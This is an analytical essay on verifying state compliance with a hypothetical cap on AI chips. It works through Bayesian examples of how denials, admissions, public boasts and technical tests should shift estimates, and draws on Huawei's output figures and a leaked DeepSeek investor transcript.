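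The choice of unit can make a starting level misleading even when the count is accurate. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market with about 15 percent of the H100's processing power. Suppose a state owns 1 million H100s and 1.5 million H20s and must cut its number of chips by 40 percent. It could scrap 1 million H20s and lose only about 12 percent of its processing power. Counting in H100 equivalents would prevent this but create another distortion because, as ChinaTalk points out, the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth and is arguably better than the H100 at serving a finished model to users. A state with a cap set in H100 equivalents could therefore hold many H20s and have more useful capacity than its declaration implied.

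A government that wants to leave an agreement will emphasise a rival's violations, while one that has staked its reputation on the agreement will play down the same violations. The rival's own statements cannot easily settle the matter. Huawei's chief executive may have been right when he said that the United States was exaggerating his company's achievements, but he would also have had reason to say so if he feared stricter controls.

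Statements of intention are the least useful to analysts, because analysts cannot check them against satellite images or chip counts. A government will promise to respect the cap whether or not it plans to comply. An honest statement can also become false when the leadership changes its mind, as Iran's statements about its doctrine show. Statements of intention are more useful when they accompany an action, such as dismantling a data centre that would be expensive to rebuild.

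### How much a denial or an admission should change an estimate

Suppose analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a state is over its limit. They also believe that 90 percent of violators and 98 percent of compliant states would claim to be below it. The other 2 percent of compliant states might miscount or read the counting rules too strictly.

Out of 1,000 such states, 300 would be violators and 700 would comply. Of these, 270 violators and 686 compliant states would deny being over the limit, so a state that denies it has about a 28 percent chance of being over, only two percentage points lower than before the denial. The other 30 violators and 14 compliant states would admit to being over, so an admission raises the estimate to about 68 percent.

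An admission has more effect because it is a statement against interest. In this example a violator is five times as likely as a compliant state to admit an excess. But only 44 of the 1,000 states would admit one, so inspectors who relied on admissions would miss nine in ten violators.

The result also depends on who else hears the claim. A claim to be over the limit can be good evidence of a violation in a confidential declaration but weak evidence of compliance in a public speech, because a state that fears invasion may gain by making it publicly. If 20 percent of 700 compliant states made this false claim and 10 percent of 300 violators still admitted the truth, the claim would come from 140 compliant states and 30 violators. It would lower the estimated probability of a violation from 30 percent to about 18 percent, while a denial would raise it to about 33 percent.

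Technical evidence can outweigh either statement. Suppose a test similar to DePue's flags 60 percent of violators and 5 percent of compliant states, regardless of what they have said. Among the states that deny an excess, it would flag 162 violators and about 34 compliant states, so a flagged state would have about an 83 percent chance of being over the limit. If the test did not flag a state, that chance would fall to about 14 percent, a much larger drop than the denial alone produced.

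Statements that look damaging need the same care. Huawei's admission that it could not meet demand gave customers a reason to look elsewhere, but it also suggested that its chips were popular. The admission could also help Huawei get more manufacturing capacity, since Moolenaar's letter cites a report that the Chinese government was rationing production at the country's leading chipmaker in Huawei's favour. It is believable mainly because Epoch AI independently found that a shortage of fast memory was limiting Huawei's output.

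Under an agreement, a government's claims would be most believable when it admitted strength to inspectors or weakness to a rival that might invade. If it admitted weakness to a rival that might sabotage its AI project, the claim would deserve little trust, because appearing weak could protect the project.

### Setting public claims beside confidential ones

A leak gave outsiders a rare chance to compare what a Chinese AI company says in public and in private. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours in a private meeting, and a transcript spread online in July 2026. According to Cunningham, Liang said DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also discussed the company's reliance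 on Nvidia and China's gap with the United States.

The private account made DeepSeek look more dependent on American hardware than its April announcement had. Cunningham found that 16,000 Huawei chips could probably handle DeepSeek's current users and much of the work that follows initial training, but that this did not show Huawei chips had done the initial training. He considered the four-to-one comparison reasonable for running models, but thought Nvidia's advantage in training large ones was eight or ten to one. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because the April announcement described what the model could run on, while Liang gave investors an idea of how much of that hardware the company had.

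Liang also had less need than most founders to impress his audience. Investors had fully subscribed the first round, and he had put up 40 percent of the money himself, according to The Low Down. That makes his candour more credible, but EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the transcript. After the leak, DeepSeek paused its next round of fundraising. Executives who saw this may be more guarded in private meetings, so a leak that informs outsiders once may make later private statements less informative.

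Inspectors would be better placed than readers of a leak because they would receive the confidential figure directly and could compare it with the minister's speeches. Suppose that half of violators, and 20 percent of compliant states, declare a figure below the cap while boasting in public of one above it. With the same 30 percent starting estimate, 150 violators and 140 compliant states in every 1,000 states would show this mismatch. For a state that showed it, the chance of a violation would rise to about 52 percent. That would justify a visit, but a penalty based on the mismatch alone would punish an innocent state almost half the time.

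Comparing a declaration with a public claim works only if both describe the same thing. A declaration of installed chips and a speech about a building's capacity can differ by a third without either being false, as at Horinger. The figures may also differ because one includes chips rented abroad or uses a different number format. An agreement could reduce such false alarms by requiring public totals to use the same unit and date as the declaration and cover the same territory.

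### Company publicity and known biases

Companies might exaggerate so much that a state's own incentives hardly matter. They have large sums at stake. Cunningham's article reports that Moonshot's latest funding was $3.5 billion and that the company was already discussing another round at a higher valuation. Ministers who get their information from such companies may repeat inflated claims without thinking about deterrence.

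However, companies do not always exaggerate in public. Huawei admitted a shortage, and *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (eWeek, January 2026) described a more cautious mood in the Chinese industry. The largest numerical errors in the record came from American officials, not from companies selling a product. Publicity should matter most in public claims about what a model can do, where officials rely on developers' tests, and least in confidential chip counts, which investors and customers never see. If a boast could bring inspectors to a company's data centres, the company would also have a new reason to tone it down.

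When companies exaggerate, boasts come from compliant states as well as violators, as in the example where 20 percent of compliant states claimed to be over the limit. Inspectors would then learn less from public claims, but they would have no reason to expect confidential declarations to be too high.

Listeners who know about a bias may still correct for it wrongly, as the American estimates of Huawei's output show. Kessler's figure for 2025 was about a quarter of actual shipments, so an analyst might have multiplied official American estimates by four. That correction would have turned "a few million" 910Cs into at least 8 million, almost 19 times Epoch AI's estimate. An analyst who asked which policy each figure supported would have done better, because they would have known which way to adjust it, though not by how much.

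Even a perfect correction for bias can't recover what a speaker has hidden. If analysts correctly estimate a 28 percent chance that a state denying a violation has committed one, they still can't tell which of the states issuing denials are over the limit.
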